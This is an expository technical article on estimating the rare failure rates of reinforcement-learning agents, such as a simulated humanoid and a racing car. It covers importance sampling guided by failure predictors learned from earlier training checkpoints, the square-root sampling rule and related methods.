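# Estimating rare failures of reinforcement-learning agents with learned failure predictors

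## Why rare failures are expensive to measure

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers call the program an agent and the rule that maps its observations to its next action a policy. Training usually makes an agent's failures rarer, which also makes them harder to measure. An agent that fails once in a hundred thousand attempts can easily go through tens of thousands of tests without failing. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed a way around this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They used weaker versions of an agent to learn which situations were dangerous, tested the finished agent mostly in those, and reweighted the results so that the estimate still described ordinary conditions.

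One of their two test systems was a simulated humanoid body whose only task is to stay standing. Each run, or episode, starts in a standing pose and lasts at most 1,000 time steps. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the episode ends and counts as a failure. The starting pose, called the initial condition and written x, is drawn from a fixed distribution P. To build P, the researchers recorded 100,000 runs of another trained agent, discarded the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall, and took about 60 million poses from the rest. The recorded agent stayed standing after every one of these poses, so the tested agent's failures can't be explained by starting poses from which no agent could recover.

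Training took roughly 275,000 episodes. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and early checkpoints typically fall more often than late ones. The median of the five trained humanoids in the comparison fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

The pose alone does not settle whether the humanoid falls. The simulator and the policy can both add randomness of their own, and Z stands for all of it together. The failure indicator c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in a fall and 0 if it does not. The tester chooses x but neither sees nor controls Z, so the same pose may end in a fall on one attempt and not on the next. Averaging over Z gives each pose its own chance of failure, f\*(x). Averaging over the poses as well gives the failure probability

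$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)], \qquad X \sim P,$$

with Z independent of X. This number belongs to the agent and the distribution jointly: a pool with more awkward poses in it would raise p without any change to the policy.

### The price of random testing

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw poses from P, run the agent on each, and divide the number of falls by the number of episodes, n. This method is known as vanilla Monte Carlo or, more plainly, random testing. Whether n is large enough depends almost entirely on the product np, the expected number of failures.

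One failure takes 1/p episodes on average, or 110,000 for the humanoid. An average wait is not a safe budget, though. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). After 110,000 episodes that is still 37%. It falls to 5% only when np reaches about 3, so a 95% chance of seeing even one fall costs 3/p, or 330,000 episodes, more than the agent needed for its training. (An appendix to the DeepMind paper puts the chance of seeing nothing after 2/p episodes above 50%. The limit stated beside it gives e^(−2), about 13.5%.)

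By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees no failures in n episodes can claim with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less often than once per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash.

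Seeing a failure is still a long way from knowing the rate. Here the useful quantity is the variance of the estimate: the average squared distance between the estimate and its own mean, over many imagined repetitions of the whole test. Its square root is the standard error, and the standard error divided by p is the relative error. Absolute error is nearly useless at this scale, since a tester who reported a failure rate of zero for the humanoid would be off by less than 0.00001. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) gives the relative error of a single random test as √((1 − p)/p). Averaging n tests divides it by √n, which leaves

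$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, however many episodes that takes. For the humanoid it takes 11 million episodes, forty times as many as the training run. Uesato and colleagues put the expected wait for a first fall at 77 hours, so a hundred falls would take about 320 days. They once ran 20 million episodes because they needed a trustworthy value of p to compare other estimates with, and two standard errors were then within 20% of the estimated value.

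The same arithmetic applies beyond robots. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that for a language model that answers 99.999% of questions correctly, it takes ten million test questions to get a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate. Random testing may need billions of runs when the failure rate is near one in a billion, the example used in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Analyzing the same data more cleverly doesn't help much. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that as the true failure probability p shrinks, the ratio of the random-testing estimate to p approaches 1 if and only if np, the expected number of failures in n runs, grows without limit.

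### An estimate within a factor of three

A 10% error in the estimated probability of a rare failure would change few decisions. It hardly matters whether the humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes or once in 100,000, but once in 10,000 would matter. Uesato and colleagues therefore aim for an estimate that has at least a 95% chance of lying between p/3 and 3p, where p is the true failure probability. For the humanoid, any estimate between one in 330,000 and one in 37,000 is accurate enough.

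Random testing approaches this target in jumps, because the number of observed falls is a whole number. With slightly fewer than 330,000 episodes, a single fall gives an estimate just above p/3, and the estimate is inside the interval almost 95% of the time. With slightly more episodes, a single fall gives an estimate just below p/3, which is outside the interval, and the success rate drops to about 80%. Uesato and colleagues note this unevenness in their own curves for sample sizes around 1/p. If we treat the number of falls as a Poisson variable, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, the success rate first reaches 95% at about 4.75/p, or 520,000 episodes, compared with the 510,000 they measured.

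| Goal of random testing | Expected failures, np | Episodes if p = 1/110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One failure on average | 1 | 110,000 |
| 95% chance of at least one failure | 3 | 330,000 |
| Within a factor of 3 of p, with 95% probability | 4.75 | 520,000 |
| Relative error of 10% | 100 | 11,000,000 |

### Testing where failures are likely

Since the number of observed failures governs the accuracy, a tester would like to start more episodes from poses that tend to end in a fall. Counting falls in such a test would of course exaggerate p. Importance sampling removes the exaggeration. The tester draws poses from a proposal distribution q in place of P, and multiplies each outcome by the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/q(x), which is small for poses that q draws too often and large for poses that it draws too seldom:

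$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(X_i)\,c(X_i, Z_i), \qquad X_i \sim q.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is exactly p. The proof averages over Z first, which turns c into f\*, and then cancels q:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(X)\,c(X,Z)] = \int q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,f^*(x)\,dx$$

$$= \int P(x)\,f^*(x)\,dx = p.$$

The cancellation requires q(x) to be positive wherever P(x)f\*(x) is positive. This support condition means that sampling from q must be able to produce every initial condition that can occur under P and from which the agent can fail. q can safely exclude poses from which the agent never falls, but a tester seldom knows for certain which poses those are.

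A good choice of q can cut the number of episodes needed about a hundredfold, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1% of the humanoid's poses are unsteady and that all its falls start from these, at a rate of one in 1,100, so that p is again 1/110,000. Let q draw unsteady poses 99% of the time. Each unsteady pose then has a weight of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, and each steady pose has a weight of 99. The tester sees a hundred falls in about 111,000 episodes. Multiplying each fall by 1/99 and dividing the total by the number of episodes estimates p with a relative error of 10%, which would take 11 million episodes with random testing.

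The general formula for the variance, which Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, state for any weighted average of this kind, becomes for a failure indicator

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 c] - p^2\right), \qquad \text{relative error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar w}{np}},$$

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that P would produce. Random testing has w̄ = 1. A good proposal pushes w̄ far below 1, and a bad one can push it far above, which makes guided testing worse than no guidance at all. How to choose q from a predictor of failures is a subject of its own.

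Testers often summarise the quality of a weighted sample by its effective sample size, which is the number of draws from P that would give an estimate of equal variance. The exact value usually can't be calculated, so testers use the approximation 1/Σw̄ᵢ², where w̄ᵢ is the i-th weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) re-examines the derivation of this approximation and finds little to justify the trust people place in it. For rare failures, its main defect is that it ignores the outcomes. A random test of 110,000 episodes has equal weights, so the formula gives 110,000, although the tester expects to see only one fall. For the guided test in the example, the formula gives only about 1,130 out of 111,000 because the test's few steady poses have such large weights, but its estimate is as good as one from 11 million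 random episodes.

Elvira and colleagues suggest a repair, which is to include the quantity being averaged in the weights. With a failure indicator this leaves only the failing episodes in the sum:

$$\text{ESS}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i c_i\right)^2}{\sum_i (w_i c_i)^2}.$$

If all observed failures have the same weight, this quantity equals the number of failures, and the relative error is again one over its square root. It drops towards 1 when a single failure dominates the total. It does not account for kinds of failure that never occurred in the test.

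### Bias and typical error

People tend to confuse two faults related to this blind spot. One is bias, which means that the procedure is wrong on average. If a quarter of the falls in the example started from steady poses and q never drew a steady pose, the tester would have broken the support condition, and the estimate would settle at three quarters of p. More episodes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

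If q draws steady poses 1% of the time, as before, the support condition holds and the estimate is exactly unbiased. But a test of 111,000 episodes includes only about 1,100 steady starts, and the chance that at least one of them ends in a fall is roughly 1 in 390. Without such a fall, the tester sees about 75 falls, all from unsteady poses and with equal weights, and reports about three quarters of p with an apparent relative error of 12%. In the rare test that does include one, that single fall has a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about a hundred times p. The average over all these tests is p, as the proof shows, but hardly any single test gives an estimate near p except by luck.

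Under either proposal, a tester who runs the evaluation once would see 75 well-behaved falls and an estimate that is too low. Running more episodes eventually corrects the unbiased procedure's estimate, but slowly, because under this q a fall from a steady pose occurs about once in 44 million episodes. The biased procedure's estimate can be corrected only by changing q.

An estimate that is off by a quarter would still meet the factor-of-3 target. But if the steady poses had accounted for nine tenths of the falls, the estimate would usually have been a tenth of p. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, in general, the unbiased estimate of a rare event's probability is very likely to be too low if there are far fewer samples than a given q requires and the weights of the failures do not vary too widely on a logarithmic scale. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is also likely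 to underestimate the probability when the learned predictor underrates the danger of some initial conditions.

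## Learning to predict failure from weaker agents

To choose a good proposal distribution, a tester needs a failure predictor, a learned function f(x) that approximates the true chance of failure f\*(x). The textbook method, fitting a classifier to the results of random testing, doesn't work for the humanoid because falls are too rare. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, a test as long as the whole training run would produce two or three falls, far too few to show which combinations of joint angles are risky. A tester who had collected a few hundred falls by random testing would already know p to within 10% and would hardly need a predictor.

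Uesato and colleagues also rejected two standard tools for rare events, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation. Both work towards failure in stages, each time keeping the runs that came closest to failing and searching near them. This requires a score for how close each run came to failing, but the humanoid's episodes return only a 1 or a 0.

### The continuation approach

Their alternative, a continuation approach, is to learn f from related agents that fail more often. Training already produces many of these, because an earlier and usually weaker version of the policy ran each training episode. The developers only have to keep the records. Each record has the form (X′, θ, C′), where X′ is the initial condition, θ describes the agent at that moment, and C′ indicates whether it failed.

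The description contains only the training progress, which is the current training iteration divided by the maximum, and, for the humanoid, the strength of the exploration noise. Many copies of the humanoid's policy collected experience in parallel, each adding random noise to its actions to try movements the policy would not otherwise choose. The standard deviation of this noise ranged from 0 to 0.4 across the copies. Noise makes a policy clumsier, so the noisy copies provided examples of weaker agents even late in training.

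The researchers dropped the earliest episodes, in which the agents failed very frequently. An agent that can barely stand falls from easy poses and hard ones alike, so its falls say little about which poses are hard. For the humanoid they kept the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 episodes. They then fitted f by minimising the cross-entropy over the m remaining records:

$$L(f) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[C'_j \log f(X'_j,\theta_j) + (1-C'_j)\log\big(1-f(X'_j,\theta_j)\big)\Big].$$

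This loss is large when f confidently predicts the wrong outcome, and its average is smallest when f equals the true chance of failure. The tester sets θ to the values of the agent under test (for a finished agent, full training progress and no noise) and computes f for as many initial conditions as needed, without running new episodes. Fitting the humanoid's predictor took about an hour on a single graphics processor.

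The other test system was a car in a racing simulator. Its initial condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes. Its developers had trained it on tracks with sharper turns than those in P, which made it about 20 times less likely to crash. As a side effect, fewer than 20 of the training tracks could have occurred under P, so the driving predictor learned almost entirely from tracks that would never come up in the test. It still found dangerous tracks far faster than random testing did, so some of what it learned about track shapes must have carried over to gentler tracks.

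### Two kinds of network

For driving, f is a small ordinary network with four layers of 32 units, and its last step squeezes the output into a probability between 0 and 1. For the humanoid, whose falls were much scarcer, Uesato and colleagues used a simplified differentiable neural dictionary, a model that keeps its training records and looks up the most similar ones. A one-layer network first turns the pose and the agent's description into a point in a 16-dimensional feature space. The model then finds the 32 training records nearest to that point. A record at distance dᵢ gets the weight wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2), and the prediction is

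$$f = \frac{b + \sum_{i:\,C'_i=1} w_i}{2b + \sum_i w_i}.$$

(The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would give the most distant records the largest weights.)

The number b is a pseudo-count that the model learns along with its other parameters. It acts like b imaginary falls and b imaginary safe episodes added to every neighbourhood. Suppose b is 0.01 and all 32 neighbours are safe. The predicted risk is 0.03% if the neighbours coincide with the new pose, 2.7% if they are at a distance of 3, and almost 50% if they are at a distance of 5. Far from all records, the weights approach zero and the prediction approaches b/(2b), or one half, whatever happened in the neighbouring episodes.

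A predicted risk of one half is very high for such a reliable agent, so the tester examines unfamiliar poses more often. An ordinary network may instead output a risk near zero for a pose unlike anything in its training data. This protection can still fail because the model measures distance in learned features. If nothing in the records led the model to represent a twisted hip, it can place a pose with one among the safe poses and assign it a low risk.

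Uesato and colleagues chose the number of layers and the number of neighbours by checking predictions on held-out training data. For these choices they did not use the final test results, which a real tester would not have in advance.

### Why relative risk is enough

A predictor built from weaker agents will usually overestimate the risk of the finished one. Uesato and colleagues use a simplified case to explain why this does little harm. Suppose that the true chance of failure is a product:

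$$f^*(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta),$$

where g describes how hard the initial condition is and h how fragile the agent is. If one agent's h is r times another's, it fails r times as often from every initial condition. If it takes a fixed number of failures to learn g to a given accuracy, the weaker agent teaches g r times as fast. An early checkpoint that falls once in 1,100 episodes would give about 180 falls in 200,000 episodes. The finished humanoid would give two.

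The value of h for the finished agent remains hard to learn, because that agent so rarely fails. But an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same constant k. It doesn't change which of two poses looks riskier. It also has no effect on a proposal that samples in proportion to some power a of the predicted risk:

$$q(x) = \frac{P(x)\,[k f(x)]^a}{\int P(x')\,[k f(x')]^a\,dx'} = \frac{P(x)\,f(x)^a}{\int P(x')\,f(x')^a\,dx'}.$$

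The factor kᵃ appears above and below the line and cancels.

Training progress is a poor guide to h. Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 humanoid checkpoints from one training run, with 160,000 episodes for each. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last checkpoint was not especially reliable. The agent rarely fails at this stage, so further training does little to reduce failures consistently.

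### When the finished agent fails in new ways

Real agents improve unevenly, and the product form then no longer holds. Suppose 1% of the humanoid's poses lean forward and another 1% are twisted. An early checkpoint falls from one leaning pose in 10 and one twisted pose in 1,000. Later training reduces the rate for leaning poses to one in 12,000, but only reduces the rate for twisted poses to one in 1,200. The finished agent falls about once in 110,000 episodes overall, and ten of every eleven falls start from a twisted pose. A predictor trained only on the early checkpoint would rate leaning poses 100 times as dangerous as twisted ones, so most of the tests would go to leaning poses, which cause few of the finished agent's falls.

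Including θ among the inputs is meant to help here, because a flexible network can in principle learn that the danger moved from leaning to twisted poses as training went on. But it can learn this only from falls late in training, which are the scarcest records. The problem is worse if the finished agent has picked up a new habit, such as a quick recovery step, that fails from poses where no earlier version fell. Then no record shows the danger, and the tester has to hope that the poses are unfamiliar enough for the pseudo-count to raise their estimated risk. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient when the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of its predecessors.

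One comparison method indirectly shows how much failures carry over from training to the finished agent. It reran the finished agent from initial conditions that had caused falls during training, starting with the least noisy copies and the most recent falls. In the median case, it needed about 10,000 episodes to produce a fall, compared with 110,000 for random testing. A pose that had once caused a fall was thus roughly eleven times as dangerous as an average pose, though the finished agent still handled nearly all such poses. For one of the five agents, no old failure recurred, and the method had to switch to random testing. Since the predictor needed only tens of episodes, the pattern behind many falls seems to carry over much better than individual poses do, partly because a single fall may have been bad luck.

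More direct evidence comes from comparing an old and a new policy in the same situations. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, retrained robot policies on risky situations. At run time, their system uses the retrained policy in situations that look risky and the old one elsewhere. For a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground, they matched 119,920 episodes by random seed. The new system succeeded in 681 episodes that the old policy had failed, and failed in 335 that the old policy had completed. Both changes would be less common in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult terrain. Some of the 335 new failures may also be due to chance, since a slightly different early step can change the rest of an episode. Still, a predictor trained only on the old policy's failures would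 have had none of those 335 in its training data.

In their test of two-armed manipulation, the old policy failed 144 of 1,000 episodes and the new system failed 133. The new system fixed 19 of the old failures and added 8, so 125 of its 133 failures were old ones. This overlap overstates how well failures carry over to the retrained policy, because the old policy still controlled 876 of the episodes. In the 124 episodes given to the retrained policy, 27 outcomes changed.

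### Transfer between versions of a system

The question comes up again whenever developers release a new version and have to test it. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied a tester that is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, an adversary that chooses disturbances during the episode, such as the accelerations of a pedestrian in front of a car. The predictor of Uesato and colleagues gives one number for a starting situation, so it can't tell such an adversary what to do at each step. Corso and Kochenderfer instead carried over the adversary's value functions, networks that estimate how well each possible disturbance would serve the adversary from the current state s. For a new version of the system, they combined the k old networks with a fresh one:

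$$\hat Q(s) = \lambda_0(s)\,\hat Q_{\text{new}}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i(s)\,\hat Q_i(s).$$

A small network learns the weights λ, which depend on the state and sum to 1. The adversary can therefore rely on an old solution in states where it still works and on the new network elsewhere.

They tried this on four series of systems. Two each followed one system as it improved. The first was an agent in a grid world, saved at ten stages of its training, and the second was a rule-based car whose blind spot shrank from 30° to 6° over ten versions. The other two series contained equally capable systems that failed differently. One was a set of grid worlds with different walls and rewards, and the other was nine cars with blind spots in different directions, chosen from 30 candidates to be as dissimilar as possible.

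Before any training on the new system, the adversary with knowledge from earlier systems did better than a fresh one in all four series, though its lead was smallest for the dissimilar grid worlds. Transfer halved the training steps needed on some versions of the improving grid-world agent, and sometimes cut them more than tenfold for the improving car. Between dissimilar grid worlds, the basic method needed more steps than starting from scratch. Corso and Kochenderfer fixed this by having the adversary learn a linear transformation before and after each old network, which saved up to half of the steps. Transfer by fine-tuning gave a good start but fell short of a fresh adversary's final performance in three of the four series. They retrained only the last layer of the previous network, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning works poorly in general.

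These problems were small, and the aim was to find likely failures, not to estimate how often they occur. Still, the contrast between the series supports taking failures from checkpoints of the agent's own training run rather than from another agent of similar ability.

### Predictors fitted to the tested system

If the tested system's failures are easy enough to find, a tester can learn from that system directly and avoid the question of whether predictions learned from weaker agents carry over to it. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, start with no failure data. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction for every point, along with an uncertainty that grows with distance from the points already tested. After each fit they choose three new tests: one where the uncertainty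 is largest, one at the predicted boundary between failure and success, and one from the region where the model predicts failures. All three choices favour conditions likely in operation, although for the first two this preference fades as testing goes on.

They applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. In 999 simulated approaches they found 571 failures, where random testing would have found about six, and they estimated a failure probability of 0.0058. The true value for this system is unknown. On an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a known answer, the average error with 90 tests was 3.6%. It was 4.4% when all the tests went to uncertain points and 94% when they all went to the boundary, so most of the accuracy came from testing uncertain points.

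This success is compatible with the argument that a binary outcome from the tested agent is too weak a signal, because failures can be rare in ordinary operation and still be easy to find. In another artificial problem, which Moss and colleagues built to resemble the runway detector, a third of the points on an evenly spaced grid were failures. Ordinary operation seldom entered this large failure region, so random testing produced no usable estimate in 252,500 runs. By contrast, the humanoid's body has 21 degrees of freedom, and a grid with ten values for each would have 10²¹ points. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests.

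For systems that always respond the same way to the same input, Moss and colleagues compute the final failure probability from the fitted model's predictions over a fine grid. Errors in the model therefore carry over into the estimate. Importance weights can't remove them, because they correct only for how the tester chose the test cases.

Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use every run both to improve the model and to compute the weighted estimate. They also correct the model's predictions with the outcomes of the real runs. In one two-dimensional test problem, five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. For a failure probability of about one in 11,000, its estimate settled after roughly 200 runs.

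However, Renganathan and Booth's method needs a continuous output, such as a stress that counts as a failure above some limit. With such an output, every safe run shows how close it came to failing, whereas a fall indicator records only whether the agent fell. For the humanoid, a tester could try the lowest head height during the episode, but this would help only if the head also dipped in episodes with starting states close to the dangerous ones.

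### Retraining the predictor on the current policy

He and colleagues also learn from the policy they want to improve, and they collect new outcomes after each update. Their predictor, which they call a criticality model, is a small network that they fit by cross-entropy to the current policy's outcomes. For the four-legged robot, its inputs are the robot's state, the heights of the ground and four numbers describing a possible bump. They label the last four time steps before a failure as positive and all others as negative, and keep only one safe step in a hundred so that failures aren't too rare in the training data. For a simulated robot arm under outside forces, they instead label every time step with the final outcome of its episode. They repeated the cycle six times with the four-legged robot and 17 times with the arm.

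Because of the labelling, the output ranks cases by risk but is not a calibrated probability. Keeping one negative example in a hundred multiplies the odds by 100, so a true risk of one in 10,000 becomes a score of about 1%, and a true risk of 1% becomes a score of about 50%. For tiny risks the distortion is close to a constant factor, which would cancel as an error in h does, but it shrinks the differences between larger risks, here from a hundredfold to about fiftyfold. Tests based on these scores are less efficient than they could be, but the importance weights stay correct because they depend only on the probabilities with which the tester drew the cases.

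The model can rank scenes well by their risk of failure. In the two-armed manipulation tasks, it scored a failing scene it had not seen in training higher than a successful one about 94% of the time. The figure for a physical robot arm was 92%, but He and colleagues computed it on the same 99 episodes they had used to fit the model, so it is weak evidence of how well the model ranks new scenes.

The policies that He and colleagues tested failed often enough to provide examples for training the predictor: about once in 2,800 episodes for the four-legged robot before retraining, and in 14% of episodes for two-armed manipulation. The humanoid falls too rarely for that, at least at first. Once a predictor exists, guided tests produce failures much faster. The 681 repaired failures of the four-legged robot alone are about sixteen times as many as random testing would have found in the same number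 of episodes. A tester could therefore start with records from weaker agents, then refit the predictor to failures of the finished agent. This would correct at least the kind of mistake in the leaning and twisted example. He and colleagues did not measure how much of their improvement came from refitting the predictor.

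## From predicted risk to sampling weights

A failure predictor ranks initial conditions by risk, but the tester still has to decide how much more often to test the risky ones. Uesato and colleagues prove that, when chance plays a part in every episode, the tester should oversample initial conditions in proportion to the square root of their failure probability. If one pose is a hundred times as likely to lead to failure as another, the tester should test it ten times as often, relative to how often each comes up in ordinary operation. This gives the estimated failure rate a smaller variance than testing it a hundred times as often.

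### The square-root rule

Suppose for now that the tester knows the true failure probability f\*(x) exactly. One weighted outcome, w(X)c(X, Z), has the average p under every proposal that meets the support condition. Its variance therefore depends only on its average square, the second moment. Since c is always 0 or 1, c² equals c, and averaging over Z turns c into f\*:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2c] = \int \frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}\,f^*(x)\,dx.$$

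The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a floor under this integral. It states that the squared integral of a product of two functions is at most the product of the integrals of their squares. Applied to P√f\*/√q and √q, it gives

$$\left(\int P\sqrt{f^*}\,dx\right)^2 = \left(\int \frac{P\sqrt{f^*}}{\sqrt q}\cdot\sqrt q\,dx\right)^2$$

$$\le \int \frac{P^2f^*}{q}\,dx\cdot\int q\,dx.$$

The last integral is 1 because q is a probability density. No proposal can therefore have a second moment below (E[√f\*])², where E without a subscript means an average over P. The two sides are equal only if the two functions are proportional to each other, which means that

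$$q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\sqrt{f^*(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{f^*}]}.$$

With n episodes, the smallest possible variance is ((E[√f\*])² − p²)/n.

The square root reflects how much a single outcome varies. The outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.1 for a pose that fails once in 100 attempts, and 0.01 for a pose that fails once in 10,000. The second pose fails a hundredth as often, but its standard deviation is a tenth as large, so it should get a tenth as many tests rather than a hundredth.

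The rule matters wherever the tester controls only part of what happens. In the wind-turbine simulator that Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, use as a case study, each run draws over eight million random numbers to create the wind field, while the tester chooses only the general wind conditions. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, had already proved a more general version of the rule for such simulators. If the outcome is a number g of any size, the best proposal is

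$$q^*(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid x]}.$$

When g is a failure indicator, g² equals g, so the formula reduces to the square-root rule. Uesato and colleagues called the case of outcomes other than 0 and 1 an open question, but this formula, published a year earlier, resolves it. The formula is useful when some failures are worse than others. Suppose two poses are equally likely to end in a fall, but a fall from one does ten times as much damage. To estimate the average damage, a tester should test that pose ten times as often.

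### When sampling in proportion to risk is best

If the initial condition fully determines whether the agent fails, f\* is 0 or 1 everywhere. Then √f\* equals f\*, and the best proposal is P restricted to the failing cases. Every test fails and has weight exactly p, so the estimate has zero variance and a single episode is enough. However, computing the weight requires knowing p, as *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) points out. According to Cao and Choe, the rule for deterministic outcomes dates from the 1950s, while the optimum for random outcomes is recent.

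Kim and colleagues say the proportional rule, q ∝ P·f\*, minimises the variance, although the outcomes in their tests of language models are random. This rule agrees with the one based on √f\* only if every input that can fail does so with the same probability, such as in the deterministic case, because √f\* is then proportional to f\*.

Their setting is closer to the deterministic case because they take a majority vote over K answers to each question and count ties as failures. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 30% of the time and is otherwise right, a vote over 16 answers fails about 7% of the time. If it gives the wrong answer 70% of the time, the vote fails about 97% of the time. Larger votes push these rates further towards 0 and 1, so the two rules select increasingly similar questions. The square-root rule has the smaller variance for any vote size, because votes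 can still occasionally fail on questions that the model usually answers correctly. The proportional rule gives the least likely of these failures very large weights. Aiming for the proportional rule is therefore less efficient, but it adds no bias.

A tester can also reduce the role of chance by running the agent several times from each initial condition and averaging the outcomes. Ko and Byon (2022), in *Optimal budget allocation for stochastic simulation with importance sampling*, restate an earlier result by Choe and colleagues for a total of N runs:

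$$q(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}f^*(x)\,(1-f^*(x)) + f^*(x)^2}.$$

With N = 1, this is the square-root rule. Where N·f\* is large, the second term dominates and the rule becomes proportional. The formula assumes that the tester can give each initial condition its ideal number of runs, which is usually a fraction, but real tests need a whole number of runs and at least one for each initial condition.

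Ko and Byon prove that when every initial condition gets exactly one run, the square-root rule is at least as good as this formula. They also tried mixtures of new starts and repeats on a test problem with 1,000 runs and a failure probability of 5%. With a moderately distorted predictor, the square-root rule without repeats had a standard error of 0.0042, against 0.0041 for the best mixture. With a cruder predictor, the rule without repeats beat every mixture. The best number of repeats also depended on the predictor's quality, which a tester would not know in advance. Failures in this test problem were far from rare, but the results give little reason to test the same pose twice.

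Another way to reduce the role of chance is to choose disturbances during the episode, which brings part of Z under the tester's control.

### Other exponents

Uesato and colleagues make the exponent adjustable, so that q is proportional to P·f^a with a = 1/2 as the starting point. They do not work out how the variance depends on a, but with an exact predictor it takes only one substitution. The weight is E[f\*^a]/f\*(x)^a, and putting it into the second moment gives

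$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2c] = \mathbb{E}[(f^*)^a]\;\mathbb{E}[(f^*)^{1-a}].$$

Replacing a by 1 − a only swaps the two factors, so the second moment is symmetric about a = 1/2. By Hölder's inequality, the logarithm of each factor is a convex function of a. The second moment is therefore smallest at a = 1/2 and never decreases as a moves away from 1/2.

At a = 0, the tester draws from P and the second moment is p, as in random testing. At a = 1, the first factor is p and the second is the share of initial conditions that can fail. If every initial condition has some chance of failure, however small, this share is 1, so sampling in full proportion to risk has the same variance as random testing, and an exponent above 1 can't do better. If only one initial condition in 50 can fail, a = 1 makes the second moment 50 times smaller. In the deterministic case the share is p, so the second moment is p² and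 the variance is zero.

An invented example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose 1% of starts are risky and fail with probability 0.01, while the other 99% are ordinary and fail with probability one in a million. Then

$$p = 0.01\times 10^{-2} + 0.99\times 10^{-6} \approx 1.01\times10^{-4},$$

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{f^*}]\big)^2 = (0.01\times 0.1 + 0.99\times 0.001)^2$$

$$\approx 3.96\times10^{-6}.$$

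Subtracting p² from both second moments gives a variance about 26 times smaller under the square-root rule than under random testing. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 39,000 episodes instead of 990,000. The table gives the same calculation for other exponents. Its last column is for the later discussion of how much work it takes to draw the test cases.

| Exponent a | Tests that use risky starts | Episodes per failure | Reduction in variance | Draws from P per test |
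|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random testing) | 1% | 9,900 | none | 1 |
| 1/4 | 9% | 1,090 | 8.4-fold | 29 |
| 1/2 (square-root rule) | 50% | 199 | 26-fold | 503 |
| 3/4 | 91% | 110 | 8.4-fold | 2,880 |
| 1 (proportional rule) | 99% | 101 | none | 9,900 |

The proportional rule (a = 1) produces failures about a hundred times as fast as random testing, but the variance of its estimate is no smaller. Nearly all of that variance comes from failures that begin at ordinary starts. Under the proportional rule, such a failure occurs about once in 100 million episodes and has a weight of 101. Under the square-root rule, it occurs about once in two million episodes and has a weight of 2.

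The variance is therefore also a poor guide to what a tester would usually see in this example. In a test of 10,000 episodes under a = 1, a failure from an ordinary start almost never occurs. The estimate is then typically about 1% too low, because ordinary starts cause only 1% of failures, and its typical scatter is about 10%. For an estimate within a factor of 3 of p with 95% probability, the earlier Poisson calculation gives about 480 episodes for the proportional rule, 950 for the square-root rule and 47,000 for random testing. So a tester with a perfect predictor and this modest target should prefer a = 1. A smaller exponent is useful in practice because real predictors have errors, and a high exponent makes some of them very damaging to the estimate.

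### Choosing the exponent for an imperfect predictor

When the tester samples in proportion to P·f^a but the true risk is f\*, the weight becomes E[f^a]/f(x)^a. The same substitution as before gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2c] = \mathbb{E}[f^a]\;\mathbb{E}[f^*f^{-a}].$$

The second factor grows where f is small but f\* is not. If f is zero for an initial condition from which the agent can fail, the proposal violates the support condition and the estimate is biased. Overestimating risk is less harmful because it only wastes tests on safe initial conditions.

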